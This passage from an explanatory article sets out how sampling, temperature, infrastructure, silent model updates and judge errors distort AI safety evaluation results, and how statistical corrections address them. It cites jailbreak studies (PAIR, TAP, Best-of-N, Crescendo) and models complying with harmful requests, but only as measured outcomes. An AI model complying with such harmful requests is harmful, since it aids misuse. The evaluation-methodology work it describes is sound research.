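| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

A flip rate depends heavily on the number of responses per request. If a request has a 5% chance of an unusual label each time, it will flip in 23% of sets of five responses and in 64% of sets of twenty. Larsen's other measure, the share of responses that carry a request's most common label, is easier to interpret. It averaged 97.7% at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1. Label changes in opposite directions also partly cancel in a harm rate. These figures imply that the harm rate would typically move by less than a percentage point between runs with one response to each of the 876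 requests at temperature 1. With 100 requests, it could move by about 2.5 percentage points.

Some flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. With three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance), 24.9% of requests flipped over all 20 responses. That falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

The judge caused some flips too. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama, the same check found one mixed set in 643. The 7.8% average therefore overestimates how often the targets themselves changed their decision.

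Stability also depended on the kind of request. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and responses to requests about self-harm the most stable, so a test with many borderline scenarios will vary more between runs. All four models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and Larsen leaves open whether larger models are more consistent.

### Are three samples enough?

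Larsen also measured how well one response represents many, using only Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge. A single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses for 92.5% of requests. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses and 97.8% with ten. The 20 responses were drawn from four temperatures, and few real tests mix temperatures this way. At a fixed temperature, one response matched the majority label of five responses for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

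Larsen calls the majority label the "ground truth", but it shows only how this judge most often classified this model's responses. The smaller samples are drawn from the same responses that determine the majority, so agreement must reach 100% when a sample includes all of them. In the paper's conclusion, Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. In the abstract of the October 2026 revision, Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

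This advice is about labelling individual prompts, not comparing two models. If the developer in the invented example had run three conversations per scenario instead of five, each model would have had 300 conversations in total. By the simple formula, the standard error of the 4-point gap would rise from 1.9 to 2.4 points, and the gap would no longer be statistically significant. With three conversations on each of 1,000 scenarios, the standard error would be about 0.8 points and the same gap would be clear. Whether three conversations per scenario are enough therefore depends on the number of scenarios and on how much they differ.

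Labeling each scenario by majority vote can even make the comparison worse. Suppose model A has a 12% chance of harm in every scenario. The chance that at least two of three conversations turn harmful is only 4.0%, so a developer who used the vote would report a third of the true rate. Model B's 8% would become 1.8%, and the 4-point gap would shrink to about 2 points. If A always caused harm in 12 of 100 scenarios and never in the rest, the vote would give the correct 12%. Voting thus hides harm that occurs only occasionally in a scenario, while the plain average of all the conversations gives the right rate in both cases.

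### When the target acts as an agent

Agents take many steps, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on 500 programming tasks, with two sets of supporting software and two temperatures. They ran each configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

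Bjarnason and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs in any of six comparisons, but it sometimes changed the score. On one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs at both temperatures. For this model, lowering the temperature therefore changed the quantity they were measuring. Another model, Devstral 2, scored about the same at both of its temperatures.

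An agent's success rate also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a real computer system. Anthropic kept the model, tasks and supporting software the same and changed only how strictly the system enforced limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than under the strictest enforcement (p < 0.01).

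Increasing resources to about three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, another programming benchmark, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of gaps below 3 points on such benchmarks unless testers have documented and matched their configurations.

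These experiments measured ability, and harm rates might not change by the same amount. The same mechanism could still affect a safety test that runs real software. If an agent crashes before finishing a harmful task, the judge may count the attempt as harmless. Limits that stop one target's usual method more often than another's would then make the first target look safer. Standard Petri conversations avoid this problem because the attacker simulates the output of every tool.

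Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although they did not measure this formally. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* names bugs and instability at the companies that serve models as the largest source of evaluation errors.

### A different model under the same name

Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. The model name in those requests may not refer to the same model each time. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. Providers can also change the system prompt, the safety filters or the rules that route requests without changing the model itself.

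*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or numbered model versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name refers to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety evaluation. Requesting a dated version is still better than using a general name, but the tester has to trust that the provider has changed nothing else.

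Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect such changes. They sent the single letter "x" to a model and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over repeated requests. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. They then monitored 189 models at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They detected 2.2 changes per model per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. Some of these may have been new hardware or software with no effect on safety. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, fewer than a quarter of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs.

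A change during a test can look like a difference between models. If a tester runs all of model A's conversations one week and all of model B's the next, any server change in between becomes part of the measured difference. Alternating between the models over the same days spreads the effect of shared changes across both. This does not help if only one model changes, so the tester should also run a check like Chauvin's, or a fixed set of scenarios, before and after the test.

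### What fixing the seed or the temperature hides

With the same random seed and deterministic serving for both attacker and target, a rerun reproduces every conversation exactly. This helps testers find bugs and lets others confirm a published transcript, but the tester learns nothing new about the target.

If the target complies with a harmful request in 20% of conversations, a fixed seed will make it comply in every rerun or in none. The measured rate for that scenario will be 0% or 100%, which is wrong by 20 or 80 points. Users will get other random draws, so deployed behaviour remains uncertain even though the reruns agree. If the developer had used one seed for all five conversations in each scenario, model A's 500 conversations would have been 100 conversations copied five times, and the standard error of its harm rate would be about 3.2 points instead of 1.45.

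The drawback of temperature 0 is that it changes what the test estimates. The imaginary target that agreed 11.9% of the time at temperature 1 would never agree at temperature 0, while a target that slightly favoured agreement would always agree, so the harm rate can move in either direction. Full compliance in Larsen's study was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because some responses were too incoherent to count as help. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products because they make decisions more stable, but a stable model may also comply with the same harmful request every time.

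A developer whose product runs at temperature 0 should test it at temperature 0. Otherwise, the developer should use the product's own settings and a new seed for each conversation, and record every seed so that anyone can reproduce a surprising result.

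## How far can the judge's errors shift a harm rate?

When a tester rescores stored transcripts, only the judge can change the harm rate. It may give different verdicts on the same transcript, or it may make the same mistake every time. Scoring each transcript repeatedly averages out the random differences but not the consistent mistakes.

### Random flips and consistent mistakes

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured random flips by showing two OpenAI models each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times and asking which answer was better. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because both were nearly unanimous on most pairs and close to guessing on a few. Flips became rarer at temperature 0 but did not disappear. These figures probably overstate the problem for safety tests,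 because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order, whereas many safety transcripts are plain refusals.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. If every harmless transcript has an independent 5% chance of a false flag at each reading, a majority vote over three readings cuts the false-flag rate to 0.7%. If the judge flags the same 5% of transcripts every time, perhaps because they contain crime fiction, the rate stays at 5% after the vote. A single reading of each transcript gives the same harm rate in both cases, so the tester has to rerun the judge on the same transcripts to find out which kind of error it makes.

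Unlike a vote over separate conversations, a vote over repeated readings of one transcript does not hide occasional harm, because the transcript either meets the definition of harm or doesn't.

The simple standard error also needs no extra allowance for random flips. Model A's standard error of 1.45 points already includes them, because it is calculated from the spread of the judge's verdicts. Having the judge reread the transcripts would reduce its share of the variance but would not show whether its average verdict is right.

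### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if the judge labels the response harmful in all k readings, with k up to 10. They tested four attack methods (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as judges and ran each attack with five random seeds.

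Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature 0, the number of verdicts made no difference, because all ten were the same. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ten-verdict success rate by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall, from 86% to 32%, for Crescendo. According to the paper's introduction, a higher judge temperature "inflates" the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points, but in the results the 54-point change is a fall in the ten-verdict rate. The target's temperature mattered less, moving the rate by at most 18 points in no consistent direction.

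The ten-verdict rule used by Monteuuis and colleagues measures whether the judge flags a response every time, which is different from whether the attack succeeded. If the judge flags a response with probability p at each reading, it flags it ten times in a row with probability p^10, which is 60% when p is 95% and 35% when p is 90%. A judge that correctly flags a plainly harmful response 95% of the time would therefore fail to confirm it in 40% of tests. For this reason, their conclusion that a single verdict overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points does not follow.

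The paper's appendix derives this result, giving the expected success rate as the average of p^k over all prompts. By contrast, averaging ten verdicts estimates the same quantity as a single verdict, with less noise. The ten-verdict rule doesn't remove consistent mistakes either, since a harmless response that the judge always flags will count as harmful however large k is. Only human labels could show whether single verdicts overstate the harm, but this comparison uses only the two Llama Guard models.

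The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. This is reassuring about these attacks, but the rule does not guarantee a stable order. For example, the judge could flag one attack's responses 80% of the time on every prompt, and flag another's every time on 60% of prompts and never on the rest. With one verdict per response, the first attack's harm rate would be 80% and the second's 60%. If all ten of ten verdicts had to flag a response, the first rate would fall to 11% while the second stayed at 60%.

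The experiment was also small. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, according to the main text, so one changed result moves a run's rate by 10 percentage points. The appendix's confidence intervals are based on 1,000 prompts, which would make them ten times too narrow. With ten prompts and five seeds, a success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%, even if all 50 results are independent.

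The success rate differed by at most 20 percentage points between seeds in most configurations, but by 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge. If each prompt had a 50% chance of success, the success rates of five runs of ten prompts would typically span about 37 points from random variation alone. The 50-point spread is therefore weak evidence that this configuration is unusually sensitive to the seed, especially because it is the largest of several spreads.

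### A different judge on the same transcripts

Changing the judge can shift the result much more than rerunning the same judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. They collected about 23,000 responses from three targets in 25 attack categories and judged them twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and once with the language model Grok 4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the "Misleading" category, they differed on 97%.

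To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a referee on the 22 disputed categories. Grok agreed with it on 89% of responses and Garak's evaluators on 72%, although Garak's simple rules agreed with it more often in four categories. One of the researchers also labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Of the other 14, GPT-5.2 had wrongly flagged ten and missed four.

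Those 14 errors mean GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of the responses, but some of them cancelled out, so its success rate was only 3 points too high. The paper's headline result, that scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator, doesn't account for such cancellation. It is calculated by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree. The success rate could shift that far only if all the disagreements went the same way.

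In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), two judges rank targets alike but disagree about almost everything else. The test measures whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4 played the user in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight targets. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 then scored every reply from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages attachment).

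| | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Turns scored zero | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Mean score in ordinary conversations | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Highest target's score divided by lowest target's | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Significant effects among 24 planned comparisons | 22 | 12 |

The two judges' rankings of the eight targets had a correlation of 0.98. But if a developer reported that one chatbot was seven times worse than another, that ratio would depend on the judge as much as on the chatbots. The judges also sometimes disagreed about whether a user who pressed for attachment raised a target's score above its level in ordinary conversations. In ten of the 24 comparisons, one judge found a significant effect and the other did not, and in seven the effects pointed in opposite directions.

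GPT-5.2 gave a 1 to many replies that Claude had scored 0. This raised the scores for ordinary conversations more than the scores for conversations under pressure, which reduced the gap between them. If GPT-5.2 had added the same amount to every score, the gap would not have changed.

The judges' agreement on ranking is also less useful for close comparisons than it looks. Their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all conversations, but the average correlation among conversations with the same target was only 0.47, because much of the agreement came from large differences between targets. Two judges could therefore agree that one model is far worse than another and still disagree about models as close as A and B. Singh and colleagues have no human labels, so they cannot tell which judge is more accurate, and they treat only the order of the targets as a robust finding.

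### Judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for responses from four open models, which were attacked with five methods using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid annotators to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642 (the paper also gives 6,442, apparently a misprint). They then tested four widely used safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

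This result does not show that safety judges do no better than chance in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed the clear refusals, which are the most common responses and the easiest to judge. A judge could do badly on the remaining responses and still be right about the great majority of transcripts in a full test. We also can't tell from the labels how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody checked the responses it had passed.

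Still, a harm rate is the share of responses that the judge flags. People rated 1,437 of the study's flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of them. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also reports that labels became rarer as the level of harm rose, which fits the counts.

Best-of-N produces so many false alarms partly because it tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would flag about ten in 10,000 harmless responses. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful in one comparison. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for harm the judge missed.

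Using several judges did not solve the problem, because a majority vote only corrects errors that a minority of them make. For some of the harmful requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

### From error rates to a harm rate

Two numbers describe a judge's average errors on a given target. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The measured harm rate combines the correct flags and the false ones:

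expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, both systems comply with half of all attacks, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected attack success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both, but more of them are false alarms on the second. The comparison can therefore be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

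When harm is rare, false positives affect the measured rate far more than missed cases do. At a true rate of 6%, each extra point in the false positive rate adds 0.94 points to the measured rate, while each point lost from the true positive rate subtracts only 0.06. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changes such as a different answer style could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. An increase that large would lower the measured rate by 12 points if half of all conversations were harmful, but by only 1.4 points at a true rate of 6%.

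In the running example, suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful conversations from both models. It also flags 7% of A's harmless conversations but only 3% of B's, perhaps because A writes long warnings that repeat details of the request. The 500 conversations with each model then divide up as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful conversations | 30 | 29 |
| Harmful and flagged | 27 | 26 |
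| Harmless but flagged | 33 | 14 |
| All flagged conversations | 60 | 40 |
| Measured harm rate | 12% | 8% |
| True harm rate | 6.0% | 5.7% |

Of the 20 extra flags for model A, 19 are false alarms. The true gap is 0.3 points, not 4, so the difference the developer would announce comes mostly from the judge raising more false alarms on model A. Running more conversations would not correct this error.

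### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this is (0.12 − 0.07)/(0.90 − 0.07), or 6.0%. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator and was published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The tester has people label a sample of transcripts, compares their labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate the TPR and FPR, and uses those estimates in the formula.

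These estimates have sampling errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. Here r is the measured rate, h the corrected rate and n the number of judged conversations, while m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful transcripts that people labelled:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + h² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 200 labelled harmless transcripts, uncertainty about model A's FPR contributes 2.0 points of standard error, more than the uncorrected estimate's entire standard error of 1.45 points. Running the test on more scenarios does not reduce this contribution, and halving it takes 800 labelled harmless transcripts. Uncertainty about the TPR matters much less when harm is rare. A random sample of model A's transcripts that included 200 harmless ones would include only about 13 harmful ones, but those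 would be enough to keep the TPR's contribution to 0.6 points.

Someone with 213 hand-labelled transcripts could ignore the judge and report the share that people found harmful. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better than correcting the judge's estimate. With that many labels and unlimited judged conversations, their formula implies that at a true rate of 6% the corrected estimate is better only if the judge correctly classifies more than 95% of harmful transcripts and more than 95% of harmless ones. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

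Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. It starts with the harm rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how typical that sample looks to the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full test − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 6% of the labelled transcripts harmful, and the judge flags 14% of those transcripts but only 12% of the full test. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too many harmful conversations, so the method lowers the 6% estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels. In PPI++, a later version of the method, the tester chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. For model A, λ would be about 0.3, which lowers the estimate from 6% to 5.4%. If the judge were no better than chance, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rest almost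 entirely on the human labels.

The table shows the standard errors in percentage points if people label 213 random transcripts per model in addition to the 500 that the judge reads. The calculation treats all conversations as independent.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Human labels alone | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
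| Rogan-Gladen | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Prediction-powered inference is as precise as the uncorrected comparison, but its estimates centre on the true gap of 0.3 points instead of 4. Its 95% interval would run from about −3.4 to 3.9 points, so the developer could not claim that either model is safer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also find prediction-powered inference more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts.

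Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled transcripts are not a random sample. Testers often add harmful examples to study the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues show that this biases prediction-powered inference, which assumes the labelled set and the full test contain the same proportion of harm. Rogan-Gladen needs only the TPR and FPR to be the same in both. That condition fails if people label only the transcripts a judge has flagged, so the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not be used for this correction.

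Both methods treat the human labels as the truth. If annotators wrongly call 2% of harmless transcripts harmful, they add about 1.9 percentage points to each model's estimated rate, and neither formula can reveal this error. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning without a precise definition of harm. Two careful annotators with different definitions will produce different error rates for the same judge.

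### Why each target needs its own error rates

Labelling transcripts for every target is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's errors once and use them for all targets. Applied to a comparison, this removes most of the benefit of the correction. With the same TPR and FPR for both models, the FPR cancels out of the difference between them:

corrected gap = measured gap / (TPR − FPR)

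For any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, the divisor lies between 0 and 1. Applying the same correction to both models therefore widens the gap between them without changing which has the higher harm rate. If the developer used model B's error rates for both models, the corrected rates would be 10.3% and 5.7%. The gap would grow from 4 percentage points to 4.6, although the true gap is 0.3.

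Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with real data, although the judges marked exam answers as right or wrong instead of looking for harm. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges' raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The shared correction widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The corrected gaps are almost exactly the raw gaps divided by each judge's TPR minus FPR on Qwen's answers, which was 0.38 for the first judge and 0.53 for the second.

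Separate error rates helped, but they could not make up for a poor judge. Rogan-Gladen with separate rates gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points, roughly three times the true difference. Fiedler advises testers with a judge this poor to make a weaker claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

A safety judge's accuracy also varies with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, an error they rarely made on other models. In the human-labelled data from Schwinn and colleagues, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

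Erez and colleagues, however, found that disagreement between Grok and GPT-5.2 depended mainly on the type of attack and hardly on the target. Part of the similarity across targets may come from how they calculated the disagreement rate, which they define by attack category. More importantly, disagreement rates can be similar even when the errors are in opposite directions, as in the example of two systems with 80% accuracy each.

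Small samples make it hard for a developer to check reliably whether the error rates differ before deciding to correct each model separately. On maths questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the judges assessed the two models, yet the shared correction still produced significant gaps of 8.9 and 5.7 points when the true gap was 0.3. In the running example, with 200 labelled harmless transcripts per model, the difference between the two FPRs would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The developer would then miss the real difference between 7% and 3% slightly more than half the time.

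## How do the separate sources of variation add up?

The standard error of 1.89 points for the gap between models A and B is calculated as if all the conversations were independent, but they share scenarios, an attacker and a judge. To find the real uncertainty, the developer has to estimate how much each source of variation contributes and add the contributions.

### Repeats of one scenario

The variance of a single verdict has two parts. One part lies between scenarios, because some provoke harm more often than others. The other lies within scenarios, because repeats of the same scenario can end differently. With k scenarios and m repeats of each, the variance of the harm rate is

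between/k + within/(k × m)

More repeats reduce only the second term. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios, so the two parts are ρ × total and (1 − ρ) × total. Substituting them gives

total/(k × m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor before the brackets is the variance for k × m independent conversations. The expression in brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is because the conversations come in groups. ρ is 1 when repeats of a scenario always end the same way, so five repeats give no more information than one. When repeats are no more alike than conversations from different scenarios, ρ is 0 and the simple formula is correct.

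Suppose ρ is 0.3 for both models. Model A's chance of harm averages 12% with a standard deviation of about 18 points across scenarios, so A rarely does harm in most scenarios but often does in a few. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so the 500 conversations carry as much information about scenarios in general as 227 independent ones. The standard error of the gap grows by a factor of √2.2, from 1.89 to 2.81 points, and the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.15, so the gap is no longer statistically significant.

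That calculation treats A's scenarios and B's as separate samples. Because both models were tested on the same scenarios, 2.81 is too high unless the scenarios that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. If the developer's claim covers only these 100 scenarios, the between-scenario part disappears and the standard error is 1.58 points.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their AI agents 64 times on each question of two ability tests and found values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77. On the hardest tasks of GAIA, a test of practical problem-solving, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with a ρ of 0.30, while GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time with a ρ of 0.63. The correlation therefore depends on the target as well as the test, so safety testers need to estimate it from their own repeated runs.

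Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of good reliability. When ρ is high, one run is a good guide to the next run on the same task, but repeats add little information about other tasks. The paper's recommended confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it uses the formula for independent runs. With 64 repeats and a ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 38.8, so that interval would be about six times too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

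For a fixed number of conversations, running more scenarios with fewer repeats gives a smaller standard error. If the developer had run 500 scenarios once each, the standard error of the gap would have stayed at 1.89 points. But without repeats, nobody could tell how much of the variation comes from the scenarios and how much from chance.

### A model of the whole test

Education researchers have long had a similar problem when several examiners mark several essays by each pupil. Their solution, generalizability theory, dates from a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and colleagues. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies the theory to AI evaluation. A G-study first estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a D-study then uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs.

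For simulated conversations, the model is

score = average + target + scenario + attacker + judge + interactions + repeat

Each term after the average is a deviation from it. The target term is how much more or less harmful this target is than others, which is what the developer wants to know. The judge term is the judge's general strictness. An interaction is an effect specific to a combination. For example, the target × judge interaction is how much harsher a judge is on one target than we would expect from its general strictness.

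If two targets face the same scenarios, attackers and judges, every term that does not involve the target cancels when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. A judge that adds 2 points to every target's harm rate leaves the gap unchanged. The terms that involve the target remain, and a different number in the design divides each of them:

| Component | Example | Divided by the number of |
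|---|---|---|
| Target × scenario | A is weak on medication questions, B on scams | Scenarios |
| Target × attacker | One attacker's style works better on A | Attackers |
| Target × judge | The judge mistakes A's long warnings for harm | Judges |
| Target × scenario × attacker | An attacker finds A's weak point in one scenario | Scenarios × attackers |
| Target × scenario × judge | The judge misreads A's replies in one scenario | Scenarios × judges |
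| Repeat | The same set-up produces a different conversation | Conversations per target |
| Judge noise | The judge gives one transcript different verdicts | Verdicts per target |

The variance of the gap between the two targets is twice the sum of these components, each divided by its sample count, because each target has its own deviations.

Adding scenarios or repeats produces more conversations, but neither number divides the target × judge component. If the judge favours B, that bias remains however many conversations are run. The same is true of the target × attacker component.

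Suppose a judge's leaning has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from target to target. A gap between two targets contains two such leanings, so its standard deviation is 1.5 × √2, or 2.12 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) defines the minimum detectable difference as 1.96 times the standard error of the gap. With one judge, this minimum is 4.2 points even if the developer runs infinitely many conversations. With three judges whose leanings are independent, it is 4.2/√3, or 2.4 points. These figures are optimistic, because a true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

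The 1.5 points is an assumption, but not an extreme one. The imaginary judge that wrongly flagged 7% of A's harmless conversations and 3% of B's shifted the gap by 3.7 points, or 1.7 times the 2.12-point standard deviation.

Adding the judge's leaning to the 2.81 points from sampling gives these standard errors for the gap, with five repeats per scenario:

| | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
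| 100 scenarios | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 scenarios | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |

Using ten times as many scenarios reduces the standard error by only about a third with one judge, but by half with three. If the attacker's effect also varied between targets by 1.5 points, a standard error of 3.5 points would rise to 4.1. The 95% interval for the developer's 4-point gap would then run from about −4 to 12 points.

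### How much judges contribute to a safety rating

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the components of variation for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons, the non-profit behind the benchmark, funded the work. Messing collected replies to 36 prompts from four models, which left 141 replies after three refusals. Three judges then rated the replies under several wordings of the instructions. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the variation came from the few borderline replies.

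Differences in strictness between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating. Differences between replies within a hazard category added 20.8%, disagreement between judges about particular replies 16.7%, and judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions 12.4%. Asking the same judge again added less than 0.5%. The three judge-related terms (strictness, disagreement and reactions to wording) together made up 73% of the variance with the full panel and 68% to 83% when Messing removed any one judge, so the result did not depend on one odd judge.

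The usual standard error leaves out most of this variation. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the full standard error, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what a typical report would show. For the safety test, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Running every combination of three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

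These percentages describe the uncertainty of one average rating, not of a gap between two targets. Extra judges help in large part by averaging out differences in strictness, which would cancel anyway in a comparison. The component that matters for a comparison is the target × judge interaction, a judge's leaning towards particular targets, which Messing acknowledges the model does not capture. Because Messing treats each reply as a separate item, the model mixes this leaning with disagreement about particular replies. The projections then divide it by the number of replies, as if it would average out.

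Messing also shows how more data can make a confidence interval more misleading. Three judges each evaluated 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena using five wordings, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the right answer. With one judge and one wording, 95% intervals were reasonably accurate for samples of 100 comparisons. For samples of 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the right answer, because the extra data had narrowed them around the answer that one judge and wording would give.

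### Five judges on the same therapy sessions

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, studied conversations closer to those in a safety test. MindEval, a benchmark for mental-health support, simulates a ten-turn session between a patient and the target. It scores sessions from 1 to 5 on a mixture of empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Five models each took part in five sessions for each of 50 scenarios, and the same five models then served as judges of every session. The average scores were:

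| Target | Qwen 2.5 as judge | Llama 3.3 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
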